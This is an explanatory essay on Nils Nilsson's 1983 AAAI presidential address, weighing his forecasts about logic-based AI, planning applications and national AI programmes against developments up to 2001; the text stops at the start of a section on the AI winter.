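# Nils Nilsson's 1983 address "Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001" and how its expectations turned out

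## What Nilsson said in 1983 and which of his statements can be checked

*Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001* is the text of an address that the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson gave in Washington in August 1983. He spoke as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's learned society in the United States, and the society's quarterly, AI Magazine, printed the text that December. Nilsson described AI as a discipline maturing around a single idea, that much of a machine's knowledge should take the form of sentences from which a program can reason. He also discussed applications of AI and the government programmes then starting up, and he proposed that researchers build "computer individuals", programs that would never be switched off.

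The address mentions the year 2001 only in its title. It doesn't describe what that year might be like, nor does it mention HAL, the talking computer in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Nilsson committed himself to less than the title suggests, so his actual claims need to be identified before they can be checked.

### Nilsson and the occasion

Nilsson (1933–2019) earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 1958, served in the Air Force, and in 1961 joined the Stanford Research Institute, later SRI International, where he stayed for 23 years, according to Stanford News' *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86* (2019). He directed its Artificial Intelligence Center from 1980 to 1984. His work there included statistical and neural-network methods of pattern recognition, according to his Stanford University page, so he knew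 one of the rival approaches firsthand when he argued for logic in 1983.

He was best known for Shakey, a wheeled robot that SRI built and ran between 1966 and 1972. It moved slowly among half a dozen rooms furnished with large painted blocks, using a television camera and a rangefinder, while a mainframe computer did its computing over a radio link. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes two methods from the project that remained in use long after the robot was retired. Nilsson helped develop both.

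One is A*, a way of finding the shortest route, which he devised with Peter Hart and Bertram Raphael. For each place *n* that the search might explore next, the program adds the distance already covered, *g(n)*, to an estimate of the distance still to go, *h(n)*. It then explores the place with the smallest sum, *f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, the route it finds is a shortest one. The other is STRIPS, a planner that Nilsson wrote with Richard Fikes. STRIPS compares the goal with the present situation, picks an action that would remove some of the difference, and treats that action's requirements as a new goal. It repeats this until it has a chain of actions that starts from the robot's present situation.

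By 1983 the field was booming. Businesses had become interested in expert systems, programs that apply a store of specialist rules to problems in a narrow field such as diagnosis, and researchers were founding companies to sell them. AAAI's list of the conference's programme committee gives Hart's affiliation as Syntelligence, one of these new firms. Dave Touretzky, who helped with the local arrangements, reported in the AIList Digest (1983), an electronic newsletter for researchers, that about 2,000 people had attended and another 1,700 had come for the tutorials alone. This was well short of the rumoured 7,000 but clearly more than the year before. Touretzky attributed the interest to press coverage, expert systems and the Fifth Generation project, Japan's state-backed programme, begun in 1982, to build computers for logic-based AI. He added that the location had helped by bringing in "tons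 of government people."

The printed address is dated 11 August, but AAAI gives the conference dates as 22 to 26 August. According to a reader's letter in AAAI's magazine, Nilsson also spoke that month at the international AI conference in Karlsruhe, so someone may have confused the two events.

Nilsson gave the address as president of AAAI, then a young society, which lists only three presidents before him (Allen Newell, Edward Feigenbaum and Marvin Minsky), each of whom served for a year. By custom, presidents gave a personal view of the field rather than reporting a consensus, and Nilsson did the same. AI researchers disagreed about his main point. The article straight after his in *AI Magazine* Vol. 4 No. 4 (1983), by Alex Pentland and Martin Fischler, is titled "A More Rational View of Logic, Or, Up Against the Wall, Logic Imperialists!" Any failed expectation in the address should therefore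 be attributed first to Nilsson and those who thought as he did, not to AI researchers in general.

### Knowledge as sentences

The robot Shakey illustrates what Nilsson meant by declarative knowledge, which is knowledge that a program stores as sentences and can reason from. Shakey's model of its surroundings contained statements in a logical notation, such as inroom(o1, r2), meaning that object o1 is in room r2, and doorstatus(d1, open), meaning that door d1 is open. Suppose the model also states that d1 joins rooms r1 and r2, that the robot is in r1, and that the robot can pass between any two rooms joined by an open door. A program can then work out that the robot can reach the object, even though no programmer entered that fact. Deriving a new sentence from stored ones in this way is called inference. If someone shuts the door, the program needs to change one sentence, and the conclusion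 no longer follows.

The same robot also had knowledge of the opposite kind. Its routine for going through a door was a table of conditions and actions. The program read the table from the top until it found a condition that held, carried out the matching action, and started again. If the robot was in front of an open door, it drove through, and if it was only near one, it lined itself up. If it was near a door whose state it did not know, it took a picture, and if the door turned out to be closed, it gave up and reported failure. In any other case it drove towards the door. The routine worked, and it kept trying when things went slightly wrong. But the fact that closed doors stop robots was only implicit in what the routine did, so a program could not extract it to answer a question or plan a different route.

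Nilsson gave the name "propositional doctrine" to the view that much of an AI system's knowledge can and should take the form of sentences, with rules of inference to use them. He also left a place for procedures through what he called semantic attachment, which links a symbol in the logical language to a procedure or data structure that computes its value. For example, storing a separate sentence for every pair of positions in a building to represent the relation "near" would be impractical. With a semantic attachment, the program instead looks up the coordinates of the robot and the door, subtracts them, and uses the answer in its reasoning as if it were a stored fact.

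Expert systems seemed to support the doctrine. A typical rule in these systems has the form "if the patient shows these signs, suspect this infection", and a specialist can read it, dispute it, or add another. AI's most saleable products stored their knowledge this way, which partly explains why a forecast based on representing knowledge as sentences looked like common sense to many people in 1983.

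### The address from beginning to end

Nilsson began by asking which part of the study of intelligent and perceptive behaviour belongs to AI, since many other subjects also contribute to it. He had given his answer the year before in *Artificial Intelligence: Engineering, Science or Slogan?* (Nilsson 1982), which defines AI as primarily the study of propositional languages for representing knowledge and of techniques for manipulating them. He compared AI to applied mathematics, in that the researcher cares about the general form of the language and leaves most of the content to the subjects that use it, with everyday common sense as a notable exception. So the forecast that AI would mature around logic grew out of a definition of AI that Nilsson already held. This makes the forecast harder to test, because someone who accepts that definition can always reply that successful work of another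 sort is not AI.

The next part of Nilsson's address deals with four challenges from people who doubted that logic-like sentences were enough for artificial intelligence. He expected the field to answer them. He then advised his colleagues on research strategies. In the following part, on the real world, he said the most about events outside the laboratory: applications, the Japanese project and its rivals, and research funding.

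Nilsson then made his own proposal, a project to build a "computer individual", which is a program with a continuing existence that models its world and its users, converses and learns. He argued that the project would stimulate research across the field. He took the phrase from Richard Weyhrauch, a Stanford researcher on mechanised reasoning.

Nilsson closed with the social responsibility of AI researchers. He mentioned a workshop on the social impact of AI at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, for which Trappl and Vasko had gathered papers from both sides of the Iron Curtain. His own paper for the workshop covered occupations and the distribution of income, a subject he barely discussed in his Washington address.

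### What kind of forecast this is

Nilsson made at least four kinds of statement, and they cannot all be checked against later events in the same way. When he wrote "we will soon see", he was making a prediction, which later events can show to be right or wrong. When he urged a project on his colleagues, he was making a recommendation, which may have been good advice even if nobody took it. His claim that work on a computer individual would stimulate research is conditional, so it can be checked only if somebody tries something close enough to the project. In places he was expressing a hope, most plainly about how researchers would meet their duties to society, and it would be unfair to count a disappointed hope as an error.

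Nilsson was also vague about dates. His most definite time limit is "for the rest of this century", which strictly ends on 31 December 2000, the day before 2001 begins. For statements without a date, 2001 is a sensible cutoff, although it is a convention based on the title and Nilsson never agreed to it. Anything he expected "soon" should have happened well before then.

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, completed the plan for its Strategic Computing programme, which, unlike Nilsson's address, made dated promises. Nilsson (2010) recounts in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* that the planners predicted that by 1989 there could be expert systems with 10,000 rules running in real time, and speech recognition that coped with 200 words from any speaker in heavy noise. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, knew that it would take specific applications to persuade Congress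 to pay. Nilsson was addressing fellow researchers and had no budget to win from them, which may be one reason he gave so few numbers. His forecasts are mostly about which ideas would prevail, and checking those takes more judgement than counting a system's rules.

Given those limits, ten of his statements are definite enough to check against later events. Words in quotation marks are Nilsson's, and the rest is paraphrase.

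| Statement | Date, stated or implied | How definite |
|---|---|---|
| AI will predominate among the sciences "for the rest of this century" | End of 2000 | Clear date, but no measure of predominance |
| AI "is beginning to find its niche" among the subjects relevant to intelligent behaviour | 1983, and onwards by implication | A claim about the present; open to a check on whether the niche lasted |
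| AI will mature around logic-like representation of knowledge | None; 2001 by convention | Clear direction, no threshold |
| Declarative knowledge will work together with "semantic attachments to problem-specific procedures and data structures" | None; 2001 by convention | Exact about the design, vague about how widely people would adopt it |
| The field will dispose of the four challenges to the propositional doctrine | None; 2001 by convention | Allows four separate checks, though people may differ on when a challenge is dead |
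| Research on automatic planning will lead to applications | The near future | Clear about the technique, with no number or scale |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project will produce superb hardware | Early 1990s, the planned end of the project | Fairly definite; "superb" needs a comparison with rival machines |
| Progress towards the larger goals needs conceptual breakthroughs | None | A necessary condition: it fails only if the progress comes without them |
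| Funding for AI research will continue | None; 2001 by convention | Direction only; a deep cut would count against it |
| "Research in the field would be stimulated" by a project to build a computer individual | Whenever someone attempts one | Conditional, and hard to test without a close equivalent |

Employment has no row in the table because the address contains no checkable forecast about it. Nilsson made an explicit forecast about work and income within the year, in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (Nilsson, 1984), which AI Magazine published in June. He argued that AI would "reduce drastically the need of human toil" and that people ought to welcome this. He gave one economic and one psychological reason why so many feared it instead, then discussed the problems of moving to such an economy. The article is worth reading alongside the address because it supplies the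 missing forecast and Nilsson wrote both at nearly the same time. Still, the forecasts in either one could prove wrong while those in the other proved right. Machines might take over a great deal of human work without storing their knowledge as sentences, or a field that had settled on logic might produce nothing that put anyone out of a job.

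## The expectation that AI would mature around logic

Nilsson expected AI to converge on the design behind his propositional doctrine. In that design, a system stores sentences in a knowledge base, reasons from them with a general-purpose inference mechanism, and uses semantic attachments to procedures where sentences would be clumsy.

### How such a program reaches a conclusion

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, was one of the best-known expert systems of the time. It used backward chaining, which means that it started from a suspected conclusion, looked for rules that could establish it, and then checked whether the conditions of those rules held. An invented example of a MYCIN-style rule is "if the bacteria are rod-shaped and the patient caught the infection in hospital, then the cause is bacterium X, with strength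 0.7." To find out whether X is the cause, the program looks for other rules that could settle each of the two conditions, and asks the doctor where it finds none.

Suppose the answers have certainties of 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for the hospital. MYCIN treated conditions joined by "and" as only as certain as the least certain one, so it multiplied the smaller number by the strength of the rule, giving min(0.8, 0.6) × 0.7 = 0.42. If another rule supported the same conclusion at 0.3, MYCIN added 30% of the difference between 0.42 and 1, giving 0.42 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.42), or about 0.59.

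The rule is declarative knowledge of the kind Nilsson valued, but MYCIN, the doctrine's best example, relied on an improvised method of calculating certainty. Standard logic can't represent a conclusion that is 0.42 certain, and MYCIN's certainty factors weren't probabilities either. If both rules rested on the same laboratory finding, the formula would count that finding twice.

Semantic attachment can be part of the same kind of reasoning. Suppose a rule allows a robot to go through any open door it is near, and the robot is at (2, 3) and the door at (5, 7), in metres. The inference mechanism finds no stored sentence about "near", so it calls the procedure attached to "near", which computes √((5 − 2)² + (7 − 3)²) = 5. If the programmer has defined "near" as within six metres, the procedure returns "true" and the deduction continues.

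*Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 1987) gives a simpler example. The knowledge base contains P(A), meaning that A has property P, and a sentence stating that whatever has P also has Q. A program can deduce Q(A) or, if the designer has attached a piece of code to Q, run that code on A. Deduction establishes that Q(A) is true in every model of the stored sentences, meaning every situation they could describe, while the attached code checks only the situation the designer had in mind. Running the code usually takes much less computation. Nilsson guessed that efficient systems would rely heavily on attachments and keep deduction, the method at the centre of the doctrine, mainly as a "fall-back".

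### Why Nilsson expected this path

One of Nilsson's reasons was that no other discipline had claimed the representation of knowledge in sentences, while physiologists, psychologists and computer scientists all had claims on other parts of the study of intelligence. *Rigor mortis* (Birnbaum, 1991) quotes a 1987 comment in which he was still making this argument, saying that AI researchers had "no grounds for a special claim" on procedures, which belonged to computer science in general.

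This is an argument about how to divide subjects among university departments, and it is weak as a forecast. A subject may lack rivals because nobody has got round to it or because it doesn't lead very far, and the lack of rivals doesn't show which.

Nilsson's better reason, which he credited to John McCarthy, the founder of the logical approach, was that a program can use a sentence for purposes its designer never foresaw, and that people can change a sentence more easily than a procedure. Birnbaum, who disagreed with Nilsson on nearly everything else, found this argument compelling and thought the logicists, as the approach's defenders were called, had largely won the debate over declarative representation. But he pointed out that applying old knowledge to a new purpose is a kind of learning, and that logicists gave little attention to learning.

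### The rebuttal printed beside the address

Pentland and Fischler wrote *A More Rational View of Logic* at the SRI centre that Nilsson directed, and signed themselves "The Loyal Opposition". They expected logic to play an important part in AI, but they resented the idea that everyone else was making tools for a logical system to call on. Defining AI by propositional languages seemed to them like defining physics as the study of nature by partial differential equations, which would mean that anyone who used other mathematics wasn't doing physics.

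The critics' central complaint was that logic doesn't supply meaning. A knowledge base written to describe freshman calculus could be identical, symbol for symbol, to one describing the battle of Waterloo, and nothing in the symbols would settle which it was about. Similarly, researchers wrote predicates such as "doorp" for being near a door but seldom asked what happened when a program evaluated them. By 1987 Nilsson accepted much of this. He wrote that the names Box and Green mean nothing to the machine, and that a designer could as well write G011 and G023. On his account, each added sentence rules out some of the situations the knowledge base could describe, and the designer keeps the intended one in mind. The meaning therefore still depends on a person outside the system. Nilsson also conceded that very little research had been done on the connections between reasoning and the world.

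Pentland and Fischler also argued that perception needs induction, because sensory evidence is usually incomplete and often contradictory, whereas deduction needs consistent and sufficient premises. Nilsson replied in 1987 that logicists had never meant to rely on deduction alone, and that extra knowledge can make a guess unnecessary. If a program already has the sentence that all emeralds share a colour, it can deduce from one green emerald that all emeralds are green. That is true, but somebody would first have to learn by induction that emeralds share a colour.

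Pentland and Fischler's most technical argument concerns two backpackers of very different weights who want to split their load in proportion to body weight. The more uneven the split, the more cumbersome the loads become, so the backpackers look for the best compromise. Finding it means solving a sixth-degree polynomial in the ratio of the two loads, which has no closed-form solution. They argue that a theorem prover starting from the axioms of algebra will therefore get no answer. A numerical method starts from a trial ratio, measures the error and tries another, and soon has a useful answer. It works because ratios that are close as numbers correspond to physically similar ways of packing, and the program can exploit this without an explicit statement of it.

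Pentland and Fischler's claim is too strong. A theorem prover can approximate the answer without a formula for it, by proving that the polynomial is negative at one ratio and positive at another, concluding that a solution lies between them, and halving the interval as many times as desired. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown long before that a mechanical procedure can settle any such question about the real numbers. Pentland and Fischler compared their problem to equations in whole numbers, for which no general procedure exists, but a ratio of loads need not be a whole number. Their argument still holds as a point about efficiency, because proving each step from axioms is a very roundabout way to do arithmetic.

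Nilsson's obvious answer was to attach the numerical method as a procedure. Pentland and Fischler anticipated this and asked whether it made sense to speak of reasoning by logic "if all the actual reasoning is accomplished in procedures". Nilsson's answer works as engineering, since a logical program can decide when to call the solver and what to do with the result. But it doesn't show that logic is the core of AI, because someone still has to find a method for vision or approximation before there is a procedure to attach.

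### The four challenges and their fate by 2001

Nilsson called the problem of exceptions to general rules the "dead duck" challenge. The textbook case is Tweety. Birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies, until it turns out that Tweety is a penguin (or, for that matter, dead). In ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. The remedy is nonmonotonic reasoning, in which it can. In McCarthy's version the rule becomes

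∀x Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) ⊃ Flies(x),

or "every bird that is not abnormal flies", and the program assumes as few abnormal things as the facts allow. With no further news, Tweety isn't abnormal and flies. If the knowledge base also states that penguins are abnormal and don't fly, then the news that Tweety is a penguin removes the conclusion.

In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale found a very simple story on which this method fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. Anyone who hears this concludes that Fred is dead. The program assumes that things stay as they are unless something abnormal happens, and it finds two possible histories. In one, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In the other, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no known reason, and Fred lives. Each history has one abnormality, so the program has no basis for choosing between them and can't conclude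 that Fred is dead.

Several logicists proposed that the program should prefer histories in which changes happen as late as possible. With this rule, the program correctly concludes that Fred dies. But Birnbaum noted that if the story adds that Fred survived, the program concludes that the gun became unloaded in the split second before the shot. He thought people expect Fred to die because they prefer explanations in which events have known causes. McCarthy's *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) includes an appendix with Vladimir Lifschitz's axioms for the story, which do include causes. By 2001 specialists had several formalisms that handled the Yale shooting problem correctly, and nonmonotonic logic had become a respectable branch of research. Nilsson was right that logicians could solve the problem, but they had not produced a program with much common sense.

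The "iconic" challenge is that some knowledge is better stored as a picture or map than as sentences. Pentland and Fischler also made this argument, pointing out that distances between points in an image represent distances in the scene, so nobody has to write them down. Nilsson could accommodate maps and images through semantic attachment, and in his 1987 paper he welcomed calculation on "model-like structures". Designers of mobile robots relied on picture-like representations more than he had suggested. By the late 1990s, many of their robots stored a map as a grid of numbers, each giving the probability that something occupied a particular patch of floor, and steered by this grid with little or no use of logic.

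According to the "holistic" challenge, intelligence can't be divided into a stock of knowledge and a mechanism that uses it. Neural networks support this view, because training adjusts thousands of connection strengths together and no single one corresponds to a fact. In his 1987 paper, Nilsson mentions connectionist networks, along with Rodney Brooks's robots, as ways to act quickly without "lumbering" reasoning, but warns that networks that don't reason may sometimes "perish in the act". By 2001 networks recognised handwriting well, but nobody had got one to plan or argue at any length, so the evidence then available didn't settle whether the holistic view was right.

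Marvin Minsky objected that intelligence is a kludge, a collection of makeshift parts with no general principle underneath. Nilsson gave his best answer in 1987. He argued that if knowledge can't be written down once in a general form, engineers will have to encode it again for every task, and "There are too many niches" for that. This is a reason to want Minsky to be wrong, but it isn't evidence that he was. The AI of 2001 also looked rather like what Nilsson hoped to avoid, with separate programs for chess, speech and medical diagnosis that shared almost nothing.

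### Defections and a defence

McDermott gave up on logicism in 1987, the year after the shooting problem appeared. His paper "A Critique of Pure Reason" was published that year with replies from other researchers. Reichgelt (1987) noted that McDermott had once held the position he was attacking. Israel (1987) wrote in *On McDermott's First Critique* that McDermott reminded him of disillusioned Communists and defrocked priests, though he conceded that McDermott was too reasonable to fit the type.

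Jon Doyle's reply must have hurt the logicist side more, because he and McDermott had together written one of the founding papers on nonmonotonic logic. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with the critique. He argued that most of what a program could validly deduce is useless to it, so good reasoning depends on choosing which inferences to make, and that choice depends on what the reasoner wants. Two agents with the same beliefs can be "competent or comatose, depending on their motivations". But he thought McDermott was too gloomy in concluding that all researchers could do was start programming. They could still write down what a program should know and prefer before they built it, as logicists did, without assuming that it would reason mainly by deduction. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, found the critique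 valuable but superficial and thought the deeper problem was inconsistent information.

Nilsson and Birnbaum spoke at an MIT workshop in Dedham, Massachusetts, in June 1987, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed their papers in 1991. Nilsson's defence is more guarded than his 1983 address. He began by granting that successful systems would probably combine several techniques, and near the end he called the declarative thesis "still just a thesis". To critics who thought logical languages could not describe the world adequately, he replied that scientific theories are also inaccurate but useful in the meantime.

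Birnbaum's strongest objection concerned contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from inconsistent premises, so a single contradictory entry can make a whole knowledge base worthless, yet people hold conflicting beliefs all the time and still manage. Nilsson had suggested keeping separate theories for separate circumstances, as physicists do. Birnbaum answered that this ties knowledge to its use, which logicists had set out to avoid. He also recalled Cordell Green's experiments of the late 1960s with QA3, an early theorem-proving program. Whether QA3 could solve a harder problem depended critically on how Green phrased the axioms, so two descriptions with the same logical content could differ greatly in how useful they were.

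He was also amused that Nilsson's survey of logical approaches included STRIPS. That planner updates its description of the world by deleting some sentences, adding others and leaving the rest unchanged, which is sensible but isn't deduction. Nilsson's own most successful work on planning was therefore already a compromise between logic and other methods.

### Probability and learning

While this argument went on, other researchers were finding better ways to handle uncertainty. Nilsson tried to bring probability into logic in 1986. If "P" has a probability of 0.8 and "if P then Q" has a probability of 0.9, his method puts the probability of Q between 0.7 and 0.9. He admitted that the method was "computationally quite intractable" for large problems, because the number of possible situations can double with each new sentence.

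Judea Pearl's belief networks, which appeared in the same years, avoid much of this difficulty by recording which facts depend directly on which. A complete table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no facts needs 2²⁰ − 1 entries, over a million. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, a network needs no more than 20 × 2³ = 160 numbers. A network also keeps track of shared evidence, so it doesn't count the same laboratory finding twice, as MYCIN could. Exceptions are also easier to handle. The probability that Tweety flies may be high given that he is a bird and close to zero given that he is a penguin, without contradiction.

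The change went further in language processing, where programs began to acquire the knowledge themselves. A statistical speech recogniser looks for the sequence of words *W* that makes P(*W*) × P(sound | *W*) as large as possible, and it estimates both probabilities from recordings and text. Around 1990 a group at IBM applied the same idea to translation, using the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament to estimate which English words corresponded to which French ones. No linguist had to write those correspondences as rules. By the end of the 1990s such methods were standard in language research.

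The propositional doctrine had least to offer on how a system would acquire knowledge. It explained how to store and use knowledge but not where the sentences would come from, and in practice people supplied them slowly. This problem was foreseeable in 1983. Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program in the 1950s that improved with practice, regarded learning as the central problem of AI in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983), a talk he prepared for that summer's international conference.

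Still, logic remained influential in AI in 2001. David Waltz devoted his 1998 AAAI presidential address to what the field had neglected, and in the printed version, *The Importance of Importance* (1999), he complains that AI had "for the most part focused on logic and reasoning in artificial situations". If Waltz was right, Nilsson predicted what researchers would work on better than he predicted the results. But his forecast that the field would mature around logic failed. Logic-based AI was an active specialty in 2001, with its own survey volumes, but much of the work on perception, speech and language had matured around probability and data.

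### Where logic did succeed

Logic had its clearest practical success in a simpler form than Nilsson had in mind. A satisfiability solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. Given "a or b", "not a, or c" and "not c", it sets c to false, which forces a to be false and then b to be true. On harder formulas the solver has to guess values, and a wrong guess leads to a contradiction. Solvers of the late 1990s identified which choices had caused the contradiction and added a clause to rule out that combination. This let them handle industrial problems with many thousands of variables.

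One such problem for chip designers was checking a redesigned circuit against the original. An engineer asks the solver for an input on which the two give different outputs. If none exists, the circuits are equivalent, which ordinary testing could not establish for a large design. Intel had a strong reason to check its circuits this way after 1994, when a flaw in the Pentium's division unit cost the company $475 million.

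These programs show that logical inference works as a technology. They give less support to the propositional doctrine, because a circuit is already a logical object and every relevant fact about it is available and exact. The doctrine was really meant for everyday life, where someone first has to decide what the sentences should be about. Nilsson knew this was the hard part, and wrote in 1987 that "Deciding what to say is harder than designing the language."

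### The bet on research strategies

Nilsson also advised his colleagues to put most of their effort into an approach he called "form follows function", in which researchers first work out what an intelligent system has to compute and then look for a way to compute it. As a hedge, he advised putting a smaller share into connectionism, in which researchers start with networks of neuron-like units and see what they can do.

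Pentland and Fischler also championed "form follows function", so the advice didn't depend on logic. It fits the statistical work of the 1990s too, when speech researchers first stated the function (find the most probable words) and then built whatever computed it. Read this way, Nilsson's main bet did well by 2001, though the resulting form often wasn't the one he expected. His hedge on networks was sound too, at least in direction. Networks had revived after 1986 and were useful for recognising patterns, but in 2001 few people would have moved most of the field's money to them. By 2026 neural networks led AI, and the small stake had mattered most. Formal logic had become the way to check proofs that AI systems wrote.

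Nilsson revised some of the address's points in "Reconsiderations", a short article that the computer science bibliography dblp lists in AI Magazine's Winter 2005 anniversary issue. In the abstract of a later talk, he wrote that human-level AI was perhaps another fifty years away or more, and that faster, cheaper computers and new computational techniques inspired by brain research were helping researchers move toward it.

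## Applications, national programmes and employment

Planning was Nilsson's speciality, and in the 1983 address he told his colleagues that "we will soon see applications of AI planning systems". An AI planner such as STRIPS works out which actions to take, whereas a scheduler starts with jobs already chosen and decides when to do each one and with what equipment. Most practical systems do some of both, but the first large successes after 1983 were closer to scheduling than to Nilsson's own work.

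### Planning systems in use

The usual example is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the research firm BBN developed for DARPA. According to Nilsson's history of AI, it helped plan the movement of people and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Such a plan is a very large table that lists the starting point, destination and due date of each unit and piece of cargo. With DART, planners could edit the table on screen, simulate the available ships and aircraft, see which loads would arrive late, and try another arrangement. Revisions that had taken days took hours or less. People still made most of the choices, and the program checked whether those choices would work. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) described the finished system nearly two years after the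 war, so the planners in the Gulf crisis must have used an early version.

Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, claimed that DART had repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI within a few months. That is hard to test, partly because other software was helping with the same operation. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes ADANS, which the Military Airlift Command developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to schedule its aircraft and crews. A typical mission to the Gulf cost $280,000, and the command had flown more than 25,000 of them by August 1991. That comes to about $7 billion, so a schedule only 1% more efficient would have saved $70 million. Better planning could easily have saved very large sums, but only part of the savings would have been due to DART, and not all of that part to AI.

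In May 1999, NASA gave control of the probe Deep Space 1, then nearly 100 million kilometres from Earth, to Remote Agent, software that could plan the spacecraft's actions. Controllers normally send a probe a timed list of commands, but this time they sent goals, and an onboard planner worked out a sequence of actions that would meet them without conflicts such as requiring the spacecraft to point in two directions at once. A second component carried out the sequence. A third, called Livingstone, compared the sensor readings with a logical model of the spacecraft's parts and looked for the most likely fault if they did not match.

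On the second day a timing error left the second component stuck, so it failed to shut off the engine. Controllers took over, prepared a shorter test and ran it on 21 May. The software then handled three simulated faults correctly and met the experiment's goals. But the trial lasted only a few days, and NASA flew the rest of the mission in the ordinary way. A scheduler called Spike was used more steadily, and from 1990 it helped astronomers plan observations with the Hubble Space Telescope.

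Some planning aids worked but did not stay in use. FRESH, an expert system that Texas Instruments built for the US Pacific Fleet, kept track of ships and proposed a replacement when one broke down. Staff estimated it did this 400 times faster than people could. The Navy stopped using it after DARPA's funding ended in 1990. Rin Saunders, an engineer on the project, later told Nilsson that the human planners "were not looking to retire", and that in naval warfare an answer within days was good enough.

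What Nilsson predicted would happen "soon" had happened by 2001. A planning aid took seven years, and a program that made its own plans took nearly sixteen.

### Four programmes, and hardware against ideas

In discussing the national programmes, Nilsson treated better hardware as almost inevitable but thought nobody could schedule conceptual breakthroughs. He expected the Japanese to build superb machines. He made no forecast as definite for the three American efforts he discussed, but their results are a good test of his distinction between hardware and conceptual progress.

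Japan's trade ministry gave the Fifth Generation project a ten-year budget of ¥54.2 billion, or about $380 million. The project's engineers based their computer on Prolog, a programming language in which programs run by drawing logical inferences. Computers of the early 1980s could make about 100,000 inferences a second. The engineers wanted at least a thousand times as many, and planned to get them by running many processors in parallel. Prolog was hard to adapt to parallel processing, so they designed another logic language, GHC, to replace it.

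Their largest machine, PIM/p, had 512 processors. If the work divides evenly among them, each needs to make only about 195,000 inferences a second to reach a total of 100 million. But few jobs divide that well, and if 5% of a job must be done in sequence, 512 processors can finish it at most about 19 times as fast as one (1/(0.05 + 0.95/512)). Meanwhile, the makers of ordinary workstations were improving their single processors every year, and Nilsson later acknowledged that workstations, and even personal computers, had overtaken the Japanese machines.

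The forecast that the hardware would be superb was therefore wrong when judged against rival machines. The project also produced a parallel theorem prover and an expert system for legal reasoning, but its software found no notable applications. Evan Tick, a computer scientist who had worked there, defended its contributions to parallel logic programming and credited it with stimulating research abroad. The project ended in the mid-1990s, after a two-year extension to spread its results. By 2001, what remained was mainly an archive and a journal.

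Alarmed by the Japanese plans, American computer companies had formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in Austin, Texas. They planned to spend $50 million to $100 million a year. Members used some of MCC's work. Its best-known AI project, Cyc, was an attempt to write down common sense by hand as logical sentences. Cyc moved to its own company in the 1990s and was still growing in 2001, but had not produced the general common sense its founders wanted. MCC shrank from about 400 employees in 1985 to 58 by June 2000, when its board voted to dissolve it.

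DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. The clearest test of the programme's goals was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck that was supposed to steer by camera and laser scanner. It was meant to drive 20 kilometres in 1985 at up to 10 km/h, but managed only one kilometre that year, at an average of 3 km/h. By 1987 it had reached 20 km/h, but its vision was unreliable in shadows and when the low autumn sun glittered on pebbles in the road. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

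DARPA's planners had expected slow computers to cause part of the difficulty. They estimated that vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, between 250 and about 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million that machines managed in 1983. Closing that gap would take roughly eight to twelve doublings, so if speeds doubled every eighteen months, the hardware would arrive between 1995 and 2001. In 1995 a van from Carnegie Mellon University, which had also worked on Strategic Computing, steered itself for 98% of a journey across the United States while people worked the accelerator and brake. Its single portable workstation was far slower than DARPA had estimated vision would need. Motorways are easier than rough country, but better methods had clearly made up for some of the missing speed.

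Speech recognition progressed further than DARPA had planned. DARPA had hoped for a 200-word vocabulary in a noisy cockpit, and by the end of the Strategic Computing programme systems could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker, though only with moderate background noise. The research groups behind these systems relied on statistics and made little use of the expert systems that DARPA had put at the centre of its plan. Strategic Computing had disappeared from DARPA's budget by 1993, but work on speech and driverless vehicles continued under other names.

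Researchers from Stanford, SRI and Xerox founded the Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI) in 1983. It was devoted entirely to research, and a private body, the System Development Foundation, gave it at least $15 million. Its philosophers, linguists and computer scientists developed formal grammars that programs could use and a theory of how a sentence's meaning depends on the situation in which someone says it. These became established research subjects, but they didn't lead to a machine that understood ordinary conversation, and the speech products on sale in 2001 mostly used other methods. Of the four programmes, only CSLI was active and doing well in 2001.

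Nilsson was right that progress in hardware was more certain than conceptual breakthroughs, but the improvement came from general-purpose chips made for a mass market and very little from machines designed for AI. He also separated hardware from ideas too sharply. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second with a decades-old kind of search. The neural networks that led AI by 2026 likewise combined a training method from the 1980s with newer designs and far more computing power. It is difficult to say how much of their success came from a conceptual breakthrough.

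### The AI winter

Nilsson expected AI and molecular genetics to be the predominant sciences for the rest of the century. This looked reasonable for about four years. AAAI's membership rose from around 5,000 in its early days to a peak of 16,421 in 1987, and attendance at its conference rose from about 2,000 in 1983 to more than 5,000 in 1986. Nilsson recalled that colleagues at SRI wanted his centre to "sprinkle a little AI" on their proposals to make them more attractive to government sponsors.

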